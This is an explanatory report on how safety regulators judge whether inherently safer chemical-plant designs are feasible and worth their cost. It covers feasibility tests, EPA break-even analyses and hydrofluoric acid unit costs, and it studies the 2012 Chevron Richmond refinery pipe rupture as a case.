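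The waterworks could reject bleach because it costs more (economic), because new tanks need a permit that the city may refuse (legal), or because bleach breaks down in storage and leaves chlorate in the water (environmental). Bleach is also mostly water, so it takes more deliveries, and the waterworks could object to the extra trucks on a residential street (social). Contra Costa Health accepts added traffic congestion, unwelcome noise and an unacceptable visual impact as possible grounds for finding a safer system infeasible.

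Requiring an option to pass every test can rule out most options, even if most would pass any single test. Suppose there are five tests, and an option has an independent 80% chance of passing each. Its chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With seven tests, one for each factor on California's list, the chance falls to 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

These percentages are invented, and real factors overlap. An untried technology, for example, is likely to fail both the technical and economic tests. If the same options failed every test, 80% would pass them all. The true share is probably between the two extremes, but an extra test can never increase it.

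A plant that studies more options is more likely to find a feasible one. If it studies five and each independently has a 33% chance of proving feasible, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a report that considers a single alternative and rejects it, even if the rejection is well argued.

An operator who finds bleach too expensive can get around the bar on refusals based "solely" on cost by also citing another reason, such as truck traffic. A stricter clause would require the reasons other than cost to be sufficient on their own.

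### Feasibility inside the definition

Contra Costa County's ordinance requires operators to implement each inherently safer system identified in their report "to the greatest extent feasible". But it also defines inherently safer systems as "feasible alternative equipment, processes, materials, lay-outs, and procedures" that reduce the risk of a major accident by modifying the process. The City of Richmond's *Industrial Safety* chapter has the same definition, which remained after the city amended the chapter in 2014.

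Read literally, this is circular. An infeasible design does not count as an inherently safer system, so an operator that considers bleach infeasible has failed to find a safer system rather than rejected one. The duty to document refusals would then never apply, because it covers only inherently safer systems that the operator considers infeasible.

A court would probably avoid a reading that leaves the documentation clause without effect. The definition also refers to the design strategies in a Center for Chemical Process Safety book, and that part does not mention feasibility. Contra Costa Health's guidance tells operators to list the systems they considered but did not implement, and explain why. Still, an operator could use the definition to argue for leaving an awkward option off the list, and nobody can review a rejection that isn't recorded. Deleting one word from the definition would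 fix this.

An older version of both ordinances had a more serious flaw. It stated that a plant "shall consider the use of inherently safer systems" when it dealt with the results of a hazard analysis or designed a new process, and in the next sentence that it "shall select and implement" them to the greatest extent feasible. Descriptions of the duty have varied so much because the text contained both verbs. The CSB concluded in 2013 that the first sentence weakened the second, because a company could comply just by contemplating a safer system. It also found that an operator had to document why a safer system was infeasible, but did not have to support a claim that its plant was already inherently safer. The easiest answer was therefore to say that nothing needed changing, as Chevron did at its Richmond refinery.

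The county's current text closes much of this gap by requiring operators to conduct an analysis and give the rationale for its conclusions. California's rule leaves a smaller gap, because the team must describe every measure it analysed but has to give its rationale only for those it recommends. If the team studies a safer design and does not recommend it, the refinery does not have to justify passing it over, because it has not rejected a recommendation.

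### Two stricter tests

"Feasible" has a narrower meaning in American workplace law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the federal workplace regulator, OSHA, to set standards for toxic materials that protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the textile industry challenged a limit on cotton dust, which causes a chronic lung disease. The industry argued that OSHA had to show that the limit's costs were reasonably related to its benefits.

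The Supreme Court disagreed. It took "feasible" in its dictionary sense, "capable of being done", and held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. Under this test, cost matters only because an industry may be unable to bear it. Lower courts have accepted that a standard can be feasible even if some firms close, as long as it does not threaten the industry as a whole. OSHA has to support its finding of feasibility with substantial evidence when it sets the standard, and an employer that later says it cannot comply has to prove it.

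Under such a test, the higher price of bleach would not excuse a waterworks that could afford it. The Donovan decision does not bind the EPA or Contra Costa County, since it interprets a different statute and their own definitions list economic factors. But the county's guidance comes close to the same test. It accepts an economic objection when the change is so impractical "that the process unit can no longer be financially operated". This is stricter than the ordinance, which only rules out claims based on cost alone. One weakness is that the guidance applies to a single unit, whereas the courts consider a whole industry, so a refinery can most easily justify rejecting a change at its least profitable unit, which may also be its oldest.

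British law compares cost with risk but favours safety. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", the phrase behind the ALARP standard. Its meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The test of gross disproportion comes from this judgment, and it allows employers to reject a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

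The employer may refuse a measure only if *C* > *D* × *B*, where *C* is the cost of the measure, *B* is the value of the risk it removes, and *D* is a disproportion factor greater than 1. The Act sets no value for *D*, and regulators generally expect a higher one where the risk is greater. In a prosecution, section 40 of the Act requires the employer, who has the information, to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

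The tests can give different answers. Suppose a safer design costs $10 million, removes risk worth $4 million, and is affordable for the whole industry. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but a test like Donovan's would require it. Under ALARP, the answer depends on whether a cost of 2.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and two honest analysts could disagree about that. The ALARP answer would be the same even if the company were close to bankruptcy, because British regulators do not consider a company's ability to pay.

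ALARP aims to lower risk, which add-on safeguards also do, so installing them first can weaken the case for an inherently safer alternative. Suppose a chlorine store poses 100 units of risk a year, and a scrubber and alarms would cut this to 10. Switching to bleach would remove nearly 100 units if the operator considered it before installing the safeguards, but only 10 afterwards, when the same cost may look grossly disproportionate. California's rule guards against this by requiring the team to work through the hierarchy of controls in order.

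Contra Costa County may already apply the ALARP standard ("as low as reasonably practicable") informally. County staff said they require plants to reduce risk to that level, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* on the county. But the ordinance uses the word "feasible" in its duty to adopt safer systems, and an operator in a dispute with the county would presumably rely on that wording.

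### The operator's case

Operators have good reasons for wanting to decide for themselves whether an alternative is feasible. They know which valves stick, what their customers will accept and how the unit behaves in cold weather. Even when it strengthened the federal duty, the EPA accepted that operators have the primary expertise and resources to weigh decisions about process design. A regulator that overruled them could make a plant more dangerous.

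This is a strong argument for having the operator write the analysis, but a weaker one for letting the operator make the final decision. The EPA pointed out that neighbours bear part of the harm from an accident, through injuries, evacuations and environmental damage, so a company has too little incentive to prevent one. Severe accidents are also so rare that operators find them difficult to assess. The agency concluded that it may be unreasonable to rely primarily on operators to decide whether to adopt any measures. California's provision for workers' comments is useful because workers, as well as managers, know the plant.

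Immature technology is also a fair objection, as with the newer alkylation catalysts. California's rule partly addresses this by requiring the team to document publicly available information on measures that refineries or related industries have "achieved in practice" or that government agencies have required or recommended. A reviewer can then check a claim that a design is unproven. The claim is hard to defend if a competitor has run the design for ten years. If nobody has run it, the operator may well be right, but the finding should be "not yet". Contra Costa Health expects operators to review new technologies, and existing ones they have not previously reviewed, at least every five years.

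A safer design can bring new hazards, so Contra Costa Health lets an operator reject a change that would reduce the hazard but increase the overall risk. The operator must document how severe and how likely accidents would be with and without the change. If the two options tie in a qualitative comparison, the operator should do a quantitative one.

The operator's best argument is that inherently safer design is harder to introduce in an existing plant, which industry groups also argued against the federal duty. The CSB, which wants more of this kind of design, agrees that it is "simpler, less expensive, and more effective" to introduce it before a plant is running. An engineer can change the material of a pipe on a drawing in minutes, but changing it in a working refinery means shutting down the unit, draining it, cutting out the old pipe and welding in the new one, while the company loses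 production. Replacing a chemical can mean new tanks, pumps and reactors. Add-on safeguards are usually much easier to install later, as the EPA also accepts.

Much of this cost depends on when the operator makes the change. Refineries schedule turnarounds, which are planned shutdowns for maintenance, and a turnaround already involves draining equipment and stopping production. If an accepted change needs a shutdown, California requires the refinery to make it at the first scheduled turnaround. It requires most other accepted changes within 30 months. A design that would be feasible at the next turnaround is often infeasible while the unit is running. New Jersey's definition of feasibility has no time element, so an operator there can record such a design as simply infeasible.

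Repairs are another opportunity to adopt a safer alternative, because the operator has to pay to replace a worn-out pipe anyway. But the rules may not require an analysis at that point. When the CSB reviewed Richmond's amended ordinance in 2018, it noted that a plant might avoid the analysis after an accident if investigators recommended replacing a part with an identical one, since this is not a "major change". The CSB nevertheless closed its recommendation, partly because state rules require separate reviews of corrosion and other damage.

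An operator can make later safety improvements harder by signing a restrictive licence for its process technology during design. Contra Costa Health accepts that a change may be infeasible if it would violate such a licence, provided the operator cannot modify the licence and it must remain in effect. Its guidance warns operators not to use proprietary technology to avoid the analysis or to skip connected equipment that the licence does not cover. Asking about future safety changes before signing would help.

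### Questions for a finding of infeasibility

A reviewer can test a refusal without knowing the process as well as the operator does. With these questions, the reviewer should be able to identify most of the weak refusals.

- Which factor defeated the option? If there were several, ask whether any of them would be enough without the cost.
- Is the option impossible, unaffordable or only more expensive? The report should use a different word for each, and "impractical" can hide all three.
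- Does the refusal cover every version of the option? A waterworks that cannot give up chlorine may still be able to store half as much, and "to the greatest extent feasible" should include partial changes.
- Has anyone else done it? If so, the operator should identify what is different about its own site.
- Until when is it infeasible? The answer should mention the next turnaround, rebuild or major repair.
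- Did the operator examine the existing process as closely as the replacement? A list of new hazards means little without a list of the old ones.
- Did the operator consider the option before or after counting its add-on safeguards? The order can change the answer.
- Did the operator create the obstacle, for example by signing a licence or buying new equipment for the old process shortly before the study?
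- Which options did the team drop before it wrote the report? Ask for the team's notes as well as the final list.
- Who on the team disagreed, and what did they say?
- What would change the finding? An operator that has really weighed an option should be able to name a price, a test result or a date.

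## Counting the cost of a safer design

The rules that forbid rejecting a safer design on cost alone do not specify how to calculate the cost. An analyst has to decide whose losses to include, how many years to spread the price of new equipment over, and what value to put on an accident that may never happen. These choices can determine the result before anyone compares two designs.

### Private and social cost

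The figures in this example are invented. A privately owned waterworks could replace chlorine with bleach by spending $2 million on equipment that lasts 20 years, plus $50,000 a year in extra running costs. At a discount rate of 3% (the rate at which the analyst marks down money spent or saved later), the equipment costs about $134,000 a year, bringing the total to about $184,000 a year. Switching would eliminate a 1 in 200 annual chance of a serious chlorine release. A release would cost the owner $20 million in repairs, lost sales and compensation, and would cause neighbours another $60 million of uncompensated harm.

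| Yearly amount | Owner's accounts | Owner and neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's expected loss avoided | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Neighbours' expected loss avoided | Not counted | $300,000 |
| Cost of the switch | $184,000 | $184,000 |
| Result | Loses $84,000 | Gains $216,000 |

Economists call the cost to the owner private cost and the cost to everyone, including the owner, social cost. The owner can honestly report that switching to bleach is uneconomic, even though the switch would save more than it costs when everyone's costs are counted. Lawsuits and insurance narrow the gap by making owners pay for some of the harm they do, but a company cannot pay claims larger than its assets and insurance.

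The result also depends on the payback period. If the owner wants the equipment to pay for itself within five years and uses a 7% discount rate, the switch costs about $538,000 a year, which is more than its benefits, even counting those to the neighbours.

The result also depends on the assumed chance of a release. Bleach is the better choice on the owner's accounts only if that chance is above about 1 in 109 a year, and on the combined accounts only if it is above about 1 in 435. The plant's own history is little help in estimating the chance, because even a plant with a yearly risk of 1 in 100 has a 74% chance of running for 30 years without a release, compared with 94% for a plant with a risk of 1 in 500.

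EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023), prepared for the 2024 rule, puts the average cost of accidents at all plants in the federal programme at $540 million a year from 2016 to 2020. Of that, $498 million was on site, mostly damage to the operators' own property, and $42 million, or 8%, was off site. At first, the gap between private and social cost therefore seems small.

That share is small partly because of the prices the EPA used. It put the cost at $293 for each person who evacuated and $147 for each person who sheltered indoors. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, Air Alliance Houston* (2026), an objection to the EPA's latest proposal, counts more than 764,000 people who evacuated or sheltered between 2004 and 2025. Even if all of them had evacuated, the total at the EPA's price would be $224 million, or about $10 million a year. The agency also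 left out several kinds of harm that fall mainly on neighbours, such as lower house prices.

### The price of replacing a hydrofluoric acid unit

For refineries that use hydrofluoric acid (HF), EPA cites costs of $50 million to $900 million to modify or replace the alkylation unit. Much of this range reflects differences in the size of the unit. The agency's 2023 analysis lists the individual estimates, four of which give the unit's capacity.

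| Project | Year of estimate | Cost | Barrels a day | Cost per daily barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delek, Louisiana: new sulfuric acid unit | 2018 | $103 million | 6,000 | $17,000 |
| Chevron, Salt Lake City: HF unit converted to ionic liquids | 2016 | $87 million | 4,500 | $19,000 |
| Valero, Houston: new unit | 2016 | $300 million | 13,000 | $23,000 |
| Torrance, California: sulfuric acid unit and acid regeneration plant | 2017 | $900 million | 30,000 | $30,000 |

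The highest total is about ten times the lowest, but the highest cost per daily barrel is less than twice the lowest. The regeneration plant accounts for $300 million of the Torrance estimate, and without it the cost falls to $20,000 per daily barrel. The low end of the EPA's range, $50 million, is a 2011 estimate for a solid catalyst from Exelus, a technology company, and is given without a plant capacity. AFPM put the range at $100 million to $500 million in 2015. If an operator submits a much higher cost per daily barrel than these, the reviewer should ask what else it includes.

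The annual cost also depends on the period and rate used to calculate it. The Torrance project costs about $60 million a year when spread over 20 years at 3%, but about $128 million a year when spread over ten years at 7%.

The EPA treats the possible $900 million bill as a reason to let owners decide. It adds that a mandatory assessment may lead refineries to give expensive options less consideration, even if those options would prevent more accidents. That is plausible, because a refinery can meet the 2024 adoption duty with a much cheaper measure. But a refinery with no duty has even less reason to study the expensive options.

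### The EPA's break-even sum

The EPA cannot predict how many accidents the adoption duty would prevent, so in 2026 it calculated how much the duty would have to prevent to pay for itself. Adoption would cost $168.7 million a year. From 2014 to 2023, accidents at the plants that would have to adopt a safer alternative cost an average of $277.57 million a year (in 2022 dollars).

- **Adoption alone:** 168.7 ÷ 277.57 = 61%, which the agency gives as "at least 60%".
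- **Adoption and the required studies:** 208.9 ÷ 277.57 = 75%.

The 75% figure is the better test, because the rule requires these plants to do the studies before adopting anything. The agency says it knows of no data suggesting that the duty would cut losses by half, "much less three-quarters". The discount rate hardly affects this result. At 7%, adoption costs $167.0 million a year. The 2024 rule put this cost at $204.9 million because of an error that the agency later corrected.

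One new measure per study does seem unlikely to prevent three quarters of a plant's losses, but the calculation mostly shows what fairly cheap measures would have to achieve and is not really a test of inherently safer design. The EPA expected all the plants together to spend $1.7 billion on adoption over ten years, which is less than the cost of two projects like Torrance's. Its price list for possible measures includes add-on safeguards such as a blast wall at about $924,000, an alarm system at $1.0 million and operator training at $20,000.

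The ten-year period probably makes the required share too high. The agency's yearly forecasts suggest that it counts the full price of most equipment when a plant buys it. A blast wall built in the ninth year would then add its whole price to the cost, although most of its protection would come after the tenth.

### Harms without a price

The EPA accepts in a footnote that its accident figures omit some damage. The 2023 analysis lists the main omissions: lost production, long-term illness from toxic exposure, emergency response, lawsuits, environmental damage, lower property values and part of the cost of evacuations.

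Lost production may cost more than everything the EPA counted. Data from Marsh, a risk consultancy, suggest that lost production typically costs two or three times as much as property damage. On that basis, the EPA estimates that it costs $909 million to $1.36 billion a year across all the plants in its programme. Marsh publishes the largest losses, so the ratio may be lower for ordinary accidents. Competitors may also make up some of the lost output and gain part of what the company loses.

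Customers can lose money as well. According to a RAND Corporation study that the EPA cites, California drivers paid an extra $447 million for gasoline because of lost production after the 2012 Richmond fire, and more than $2.4 billion extra because of a 2015 accident at the Torrance refinery. Part of that money went to other refiners through higher prices, so it was not all a loss to society, but an operator has no reason to count any of it.

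House prices are another large omission. Guignet and colleagues, whose work the agency also cites, found that homes near a plant lost 2% to 3% of their value after an accident with off-site effects, and that the loss lasted 10 to 12 years. They estimated the total loss at $39.5 billion around 661 plants, or about $60 million per plant. An analyst could not simply add this to the other losses, because buyers may be paying less out of fear of the injuries and evacuations already counted.

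Some accidents are missing from the data altogether. In 2019 a fire and explosions in the HF unit of a Philadelphia refinery released some of the acid, and the refinery later closed. The company removed the unit from the federal programme before its next report was due, so according to EPA the accident never entered the database. The 2026 average also relies on operators' reports, so it probably omits this accident. If so, the agency is judging a duty aimed partly at HF units without counting one of the most serious recent accidents at such a unit.

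### How one very large accident changes the sum

Most chemical accidents cost little, but a few cost a great deal. The median accident from 2016 to 2020 cost $50,000, while the average was about $5.5 million. None of the accidents in those years was on the scale of the 1989 explosion at the Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 workers, injured at least 150 more people and caused $1.8 billion in property damage. Including the deaths and injuries at the EPA's values brings the total to about $2.05 billion.

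If such an accident happens at one of the covered plants about once in 35 years, a ten-year record has roughly a 75% chance of containing none, which makes the average loss too low. A record that contains one makes the average much too high.

The top row of the table is the EPA's own calculation, and the other rows repeat it under different assumptions. The bottom row assumes that property damage makes up the same share of losses at the covered plants as across the whole programme.

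| Losses counted | Average per year | Share that adoption must prevent | Share with studies included |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's record for 2014–2023 | $278 million | 61% | 75% |
| Plus one Phillips-sized accident every 35 years | $336 million | 50% | 62% |
| Plus one Phillips-sized accident in the ten years | $482 million | 35% | 43% |
| EPA's record plus lost production at twice the property damage | $745 million | 23% | 28% |

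Preventing rare disasters probably does not justify the duty on its own. If adoption prevented a fifth of ordinary losses, it would also have to prevent an accident like Phillips about every 13 years to cover the $208.9 million, and such accidents seem to be rarer than that. Counting lost production, which is much more routine, changes the result more. An analyst can justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster, so a report that relies on one should state its expected frequency.

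A short accident record is particularly bad for judging inherently safer designs. Holding less of a toxic substance limits the largest possible release, and the largest releases are the least likely to appear in ten years of data.

In 2024 the EPA used similar figures to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of the whole rule, $256.9 million a year, with the $540 million in losses at all plants. If each accident had the average cost, the rule would have to prevent about 47 of the roughly 100 accidents a year to break even. But the agency pointed out that preventing a single high-cost accident each year would be enough. It gave weight to catastrophes and to the harms it could not price, and judged the costs reasonable.

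In both 2024 and 2026, it had no data on how far each requirement would reduce accidents. In 2024 it was willing to act anyway because the possible losses were so large, but in 2026 it treated the lack of data as a reason not to impose the cost. This disagreement is about who should have to prove their case, so more careful arithmetic cannot settle it.

### Six refineries and most of the losses

The EPA also found that six of the 43 refineries with HF alkylation units accounted for 89% of the group's accident costs from 2014 to 2023. Costs averaged $31.8 million per refinery over the ten years, which implies averages of about $200 million for the six and about $4 million for the others. The agency tentatively concludes that most of these refineries manage their risks effectively. It would rather inspect the plants that have accidents and, where necessary, use enforcement to make them adopt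 safer measures.

There is a good case for targeting. The EPA describes a past accident as one of the best predictors of future ones. One of its critics, the director of the environmental group Air Alliance Houston, complains in E&E News' *Potentially lethal chemical takes center stage in EPA reg fight* of accidents "by some of the same facilities over and over again". The 2024 rule was itself partly targeted, since a recent accident was one of the triggers for the adoption duty.

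But the 89% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because luck could produce the same pattern. Suppose all 43 refineries were equally well run, and each had a 1.5% chance per year of a very costly accident. After ten years, about six would have had one, and those six would account for nearly all the losses. To tell bad management from bad luck, the agency would need to know whether the same six did worse in earlier years, had more near misses or failed more inspections.

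The losses also appear to cover the whole refinery, not just the HF unit. They may reflect how well a company maintains its pipes, but they are a poor measure of the chance of a rare toxic cloud. A refinery can go for decades without a major release and still hold enough acid to endanger a city, so inspecting it only after its first disaster would be too late to protect the people nearby.

The concentration therefore supports inspecting the six refineries first, though it does not show that the other 37 are safe. It is also a good reason to distrust the $31.8 million average, which describes hardly any of the 43.

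### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Industry's main objection is that the duty would improve safety very little. When the 2024 rule was still a proposal, AFPM told the government that it was "prohibitively expensive" and would not improve safety, according to E&E News. Shah (2024) testified to a House committee that the required analysis would dramatically increase costs and workload with "minimal, if any" improvement.

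An operator has limited engineers and money, so replacing a process leaves less of both for inspecting pipes or repairing alarms. A refinery with badly corroded pipes may well save more lives by replacing them than by changing its acid. The EPA says in its 2026 proposal that several layers of ordinary safeguards may protect people as well as some inherently safer technologies do, or better, at lower cost. For the price of the Torrance project, a company could build more than 900 of the blast walls on the agency's list.

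The objection is strongest against a rule that requires a particular technology, and weaker against the 2024 rule, which lets the operator choose add-on safeguards instead. The objection also assumes that money not spent on a safer design would go to other safety work, but the company could pay it to shareholders. The EPA's proposal does not require operators to spend any of the savings on safety.

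An operator can still make the argument properly in its analysis. To do so, it should name the safeguard it would buy instead, estimate how much risk each option removes per dollar, include harm to neighbours in both estimates, and commit to a date for installing the option that removes more risk per dollar.

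## Writing the report: the Chevron Richmond refinery

An operator records its choices about comparators, feasibility and cost in an analysis that few people outside the plant ever read. Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, is the best-documented exception. In 2009 the company checked its crude unit for inherently safer options, and in 2011 county inspectors found that the refinery's analyses met the county's guidelines. In 2012 a corroded pipe in that unit burst. Federal investigators then published part of the analysis, along with warnings that Chevron's staff had given. Their account is mainly in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), a draft that the board adopted with some changes, and in its final report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015).

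### How the pipe failed

A crude unit heats crude oil and separates it into several streams. At Richmond, one of these, light gas oil, left the unit's main column at about 640°F through an 8-inch carbon-steel pipe that dated from 1976. At that temperature, the sulfur compounds in the oil cause sulfidation corrosion.

The speed of this corrosion depends partly on how much silicon the steel contains. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than carbon steel with more. Some manufacturing standards set no minimum silicon content, so two old pieces welded end to end can corrode at very different rates. The 52-inch section that burst at Richmond contained 0.01% silicon. The elbow next to it contained 0.16% and had lost much less metal.

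Refinery inspectors measure a pipe's thickness at fixed points, usually on elbows and fittings, because turbulence tends to wear those fastest. But elbows and fittings also tend to contain more silicon, which slows this kind of corrosion, so the inspectors were mostly measuring the parts that would last longest. The 8-inch pipe had 19 measuring points, none on the section that burst.

Conditions inside the pipe had also become more corrosive. In 1991 the refinery shut down equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide, the most corrosive of the sulfur compounds, from this stream. It also began buying crude oil with more sulfur, and the sulfur content rose nearly 85% between 1984 and 2012. Chevron did not formally review how either change would affect the pipe. The section lost about a third of its original wall thickness in its first 26 years and another 57% in its last ten, more than four times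 as fast.

On the afternoon of August 6, 2012, an operator found a puddle under the pipe, which was dripping about 40 times a minute. A group gathered, and inspectors told them that recent measurements indicated the pipe would last until 2016. The group therefore suspected local damage, such as rubbing against a support, and considered clamping the leak. The unit kept running while firefighters tried to pull off the insulation. A pole they used probably punctured the pipe, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's press release *CSB Draft Interim Report on 2012 Chevron Fire* (2013).

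The leak grew, and a cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees. The cloud caught fire about two minutes later. All 19 escaped, including a firefighter whose fire engine was inside the fireball, and six employees suffered minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people sought medical treatment for complaints such as chest pain and shortness of breath, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them. The crude unit was still out of service eight months later.

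### Six recommendations in ten years

Chevron knew a great deal about sulfidation. Its staff had led the writing of the industry's guidance on it, and between 2002 and 2011 they recommended at least six times that this line be inspected more thoroughly or replaced with higher-chromium steel (5-chrome, for example, has about 5% chromium).

| Year | Who recommended it | Recommendation | What the refinery did |
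|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The unit's inspector | Replace the line with 5-chrome at the 2007 shutdown | Replaced only the part after the pumps, with 9-chrome |
| 2006 | A team of engineers, a metallurgist and an inspector | Monitor the whole line continuously | Put experimental sensors on a different part of the line |
| 2007 | The unit's inspector | Replace the whole line with 5-chrome | Decided that the part before the pumps would last until 2011 |
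| 2009 | Chevron's corrosion experts, then the refinery's materials group | Measure every piece once, or replace the line with 9-chrome | Did neither |
| 2011 | Staff who reviewed the unit before the shutdown | Upgrade to 5-chrome | Left the 8-inch pipe in place |
| 2011 | The unit's inspector and metallurgist | Upgrade to 9-chrome | Refused, citing measurements from elbows |

In 2002, an inspector measured the section of pipe that later burst, although it was not a regular measuring point. The inspector reported that the line was running about 100°F above the limit for carbon steel in this service and had four years left before its wall thinned to 0.14 inches, the point at which the refinery would discard it. Managers praised the discovery as "a save".

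The four-year estimate was about right. The wall near the rupture was about 0.22 inches thick in 2002 and about 0.03 inches in 2012. If it thinned at a steady rate, it passed 0.14 inches in 2006, before the shutdown at which Chevron was supposed to replace it, and was about 0.05 inches thick by the 2011 shutdown.

Nobody at the refinery knew this, because nobody measured the section again. The 2002 result went into a note in the inspection database, not into the part that staff used to track corrosion. The change form for the 2007 shutdown described the whole line as needing replacement but authorised work only on the part after the pumps, which ran at higher pressure and needed a thicker wall. Chevron installed sensors instead of doing a full inspection, but the sensors were unreliable, and no one followed up with measurements by hand.

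In January 2007 another low-silicon pipe in the same unit burst and caught fire, injuring a worker. Chevron told the county that it had upgraded the metal as an inherently safer solution. According to the CSB, Chevron had upgraded only the piece that failed.

In 2009 Chevron's corrosion experts advised its refineries to measure every piece of their high-risk lines once. Richmond's materials group ranked the gas-oil line as high risk and proposed replacing it instead. The planners rejected the replacement, and the refinery never went back to the cheaper option of measuring every piece.

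To refuse again in 2011, Chevron had to lower the wall thickness that triggers an engineering review. By then even the incomplete measurements suggested that the 8-inch pipe would fall below the existing trigger of 0.14 inches before the next shutdown in 2016. An engineer had calculated that one small component needed only 0.036 inches of wall to carry its load. Staff applied that figure to the entire 8-inch pipe and used it to justify lowering the trigger to 0.10 inches, which kept the predicted thickness above the trigger until after 2016. An industry guide gives a default minimum of 0.11 inches for pipes of this size, even for cooler service. The CSB found that Chevron did not require a group to check the reliability of the data before anyone lowered such a limit.

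During the same shutdown, the refinery found that parts of a 12-inch pipe carrying the same oil had become so thin that it had to replace them, and it used carbon steel again.

The planners followed their procedure each time. A shutdown has limited time and money, so planners must be able to turn down work, and Chevron's written criteria gave priority to equipment that would not last until the next shutdown. On the available data, the 8-inch pipe would last that long, and the company experts' advice did not count as a reason to make an exception. Staff could appeal informally to the unit's manager, but those who wanted the pipe replaced never did. No senior manager was responsible for ensuring that the refinery followed the experts' advice.

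### The 2009 hazard analysis

Richmond's ordinance required Chevron to consider inherently safer systems when it carried out a process hazard analysis (PHA). This requirement gave the refinery another chance, besides shutdown planning, to deal with the pipe.

For each part of the unit, the team listed possible failures, their causes and consequences, and the safeguards against them. It considered a leak or rupture of the gas-oil line but did not list corrosion as a possible cause. Chevron's corrosion specialists were not on the team. A crude-unit expert reviewed parts of the study with the team but did not notice the omission either. The team listed safeguards for the unit, such as suitable metal, effective inspection and extra wall thickness, without checking that they worked.

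The team looked for inherently safer options using an optional checklist from Contra Costa County, which enforces the ordinance for the city. The county meant the checklist to start a discussion and advised refineries that some items might need people from outside the PHA team. Chevron had the same people do both studies. These are some of the prompts, with Chevron's answers condensed.

| Prompt | Chevron's answer | What a reviewer would still need |
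|---|---|---|
| Use the smallest pipes? | They are already as small as the unit's capacity allows | The calculation |
| Substitute less hazardous raw materials? | The present ones are of minimal hazard | The sulfur content of the crude oil, and its trend |
| Dilute hazardous raw materials? | Already done where applicable | Where it applies |
| Minimise effects off site? | The unit is at a distance from public areas | The distance, and how far smoke or vapour could travel |
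| Make valves easy to operate correctly? | In general, their arrangement is logical | The exceptions |
| Use corrosion-resistant material? | The walls are conservatively thick, with an allowance for corrosion | A comparison of materials |

The last answer is about thickness, although the prompt is about material. A thicker wall gives corrosion more metal to consume, while a better alloy slows the corrosion. According to an industry chart that the CSB reproduces, 9-chrome resists sulfidation about eight times as well as carbon steel. It also avoids the large differences between neighbouring pieces, and inspectors can confirm its chromium content with a portable instrument. The refinery had installed 9-chrome in the next part of this line two years earlier, but the team did not compare any materials in its answer.

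The study produced only three recommendations on inherent safety, and none was about corrosion or the metal of the pipes. All three began with "consider", two of them with "consider evaluating", so the refinery could carry them out just by discussing them.

The CSB called the result a "check-the-box" exercise. Its investigators chose these examples after the fire, so they may be among the weaker answers in the file. But the answer on corrosion-resistant material matters most here, and better answers about valves would not make up for it.

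### The 2011 audit

County inspectors audited the refinery in 2011. They examined how Chevron had included the search for inherently safer systems in its hazard analyses, and concluded that the analyses followed the county's guidelines. That same year, the refinery's planners rejected the upgrade for the last time.

The CSB argues that this approval signalled to Chevron that a minimal analysis was enough. That seems likely, though the inspectors may also have applied their standard correctly. The ordinance did not yet require evidence for a claim that a plant was already safe enough, so inspectors could confirm that the team had completed the study and answered the prompts, but they had little basis for demanding a comparison of steels.

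The state's workplace regulator did not focus on this weakness even after the fire. It issued 25 citations, with proposed fines of nearly $1 million. Only one citation concerned the hazard analysis, and it was about hazards from neighbouring units. State rules did not require the company to document that its safeguards were effective.

### Whether a better analysis would have saved the pipe

On one reading of the case, more analysis would not have helped much. Chevron's staff had repeatedly identified the hazard, the line and the safer metal, so another study would only have added a seventh recommendation to the six already made. *Federal Investigators Conclude Chevron Refinery Fire Should Trigger Regulatory Reform*, a news report, quotes the CSB's chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, telling a public meeting in 2013 that "The ultimate issue here is not (pipe) corrosion", but how to make effective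 corporate decisions. Chevron (2013), describing its own investigation, called the causes "multifaceted".

This reading is strong, but a seventh recommendation could have differed from the first six because it would have been part of a hazard analysis. Staff sent the first six to shutdown planners, who could refuse them under an internal procedure that no regulator monitored. Federal and state safety rules require an employer to resolve a hazard analysis team's recommendations in good time and to document how. If the team had recommended replacing the pipe with 9-chrome, the county's inspectors could have seen that recommendation in 2011. Chevron might still have refused it, but it would have needed a written reason, and "infeasible" would have been hard to defend for a metal already in use a short distance along the same line.

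The investigators preferred a stricter duty. According to the CSB, Chevron would have upgraded the pipe years earlier if it had followed its own staff's advice, or if a regulation had required it to adopt inherently safer systems during repairs. The 2011 shutdown supports this claim. The refinery replaced parts of the 12-inch pipe with more carbon steel, and a rule covering significant repairs could have forced it to compare metals while workers were already cutting out old pipe.

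But the ordinance already contained a duty to adopt feasible safer systems, and this had not been enough. Chevron's planners also believed that the 8-inch pipe was sound, so a duty triggered by repairs would not have applied to it. To enforce a stricter duty, an inspector would have had to know about the 2002 measurement or the refused requests.

The board seems to have recognised this. The draft asked the city to "periodically monitor and confirm" that a new review of corrosion was working and that Chevron completed the necessary work. The adopted version, in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Refinery Fire*, asks the city to ensure this, gives the county a similar task, and specifies that recommendations must be completed too. In the board's *Chevron Regulatory Public Meeting Final Presentation* (2014), staff went further and favoured a system in which regulators could make refineries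 carry out their own technically sound recommendations.

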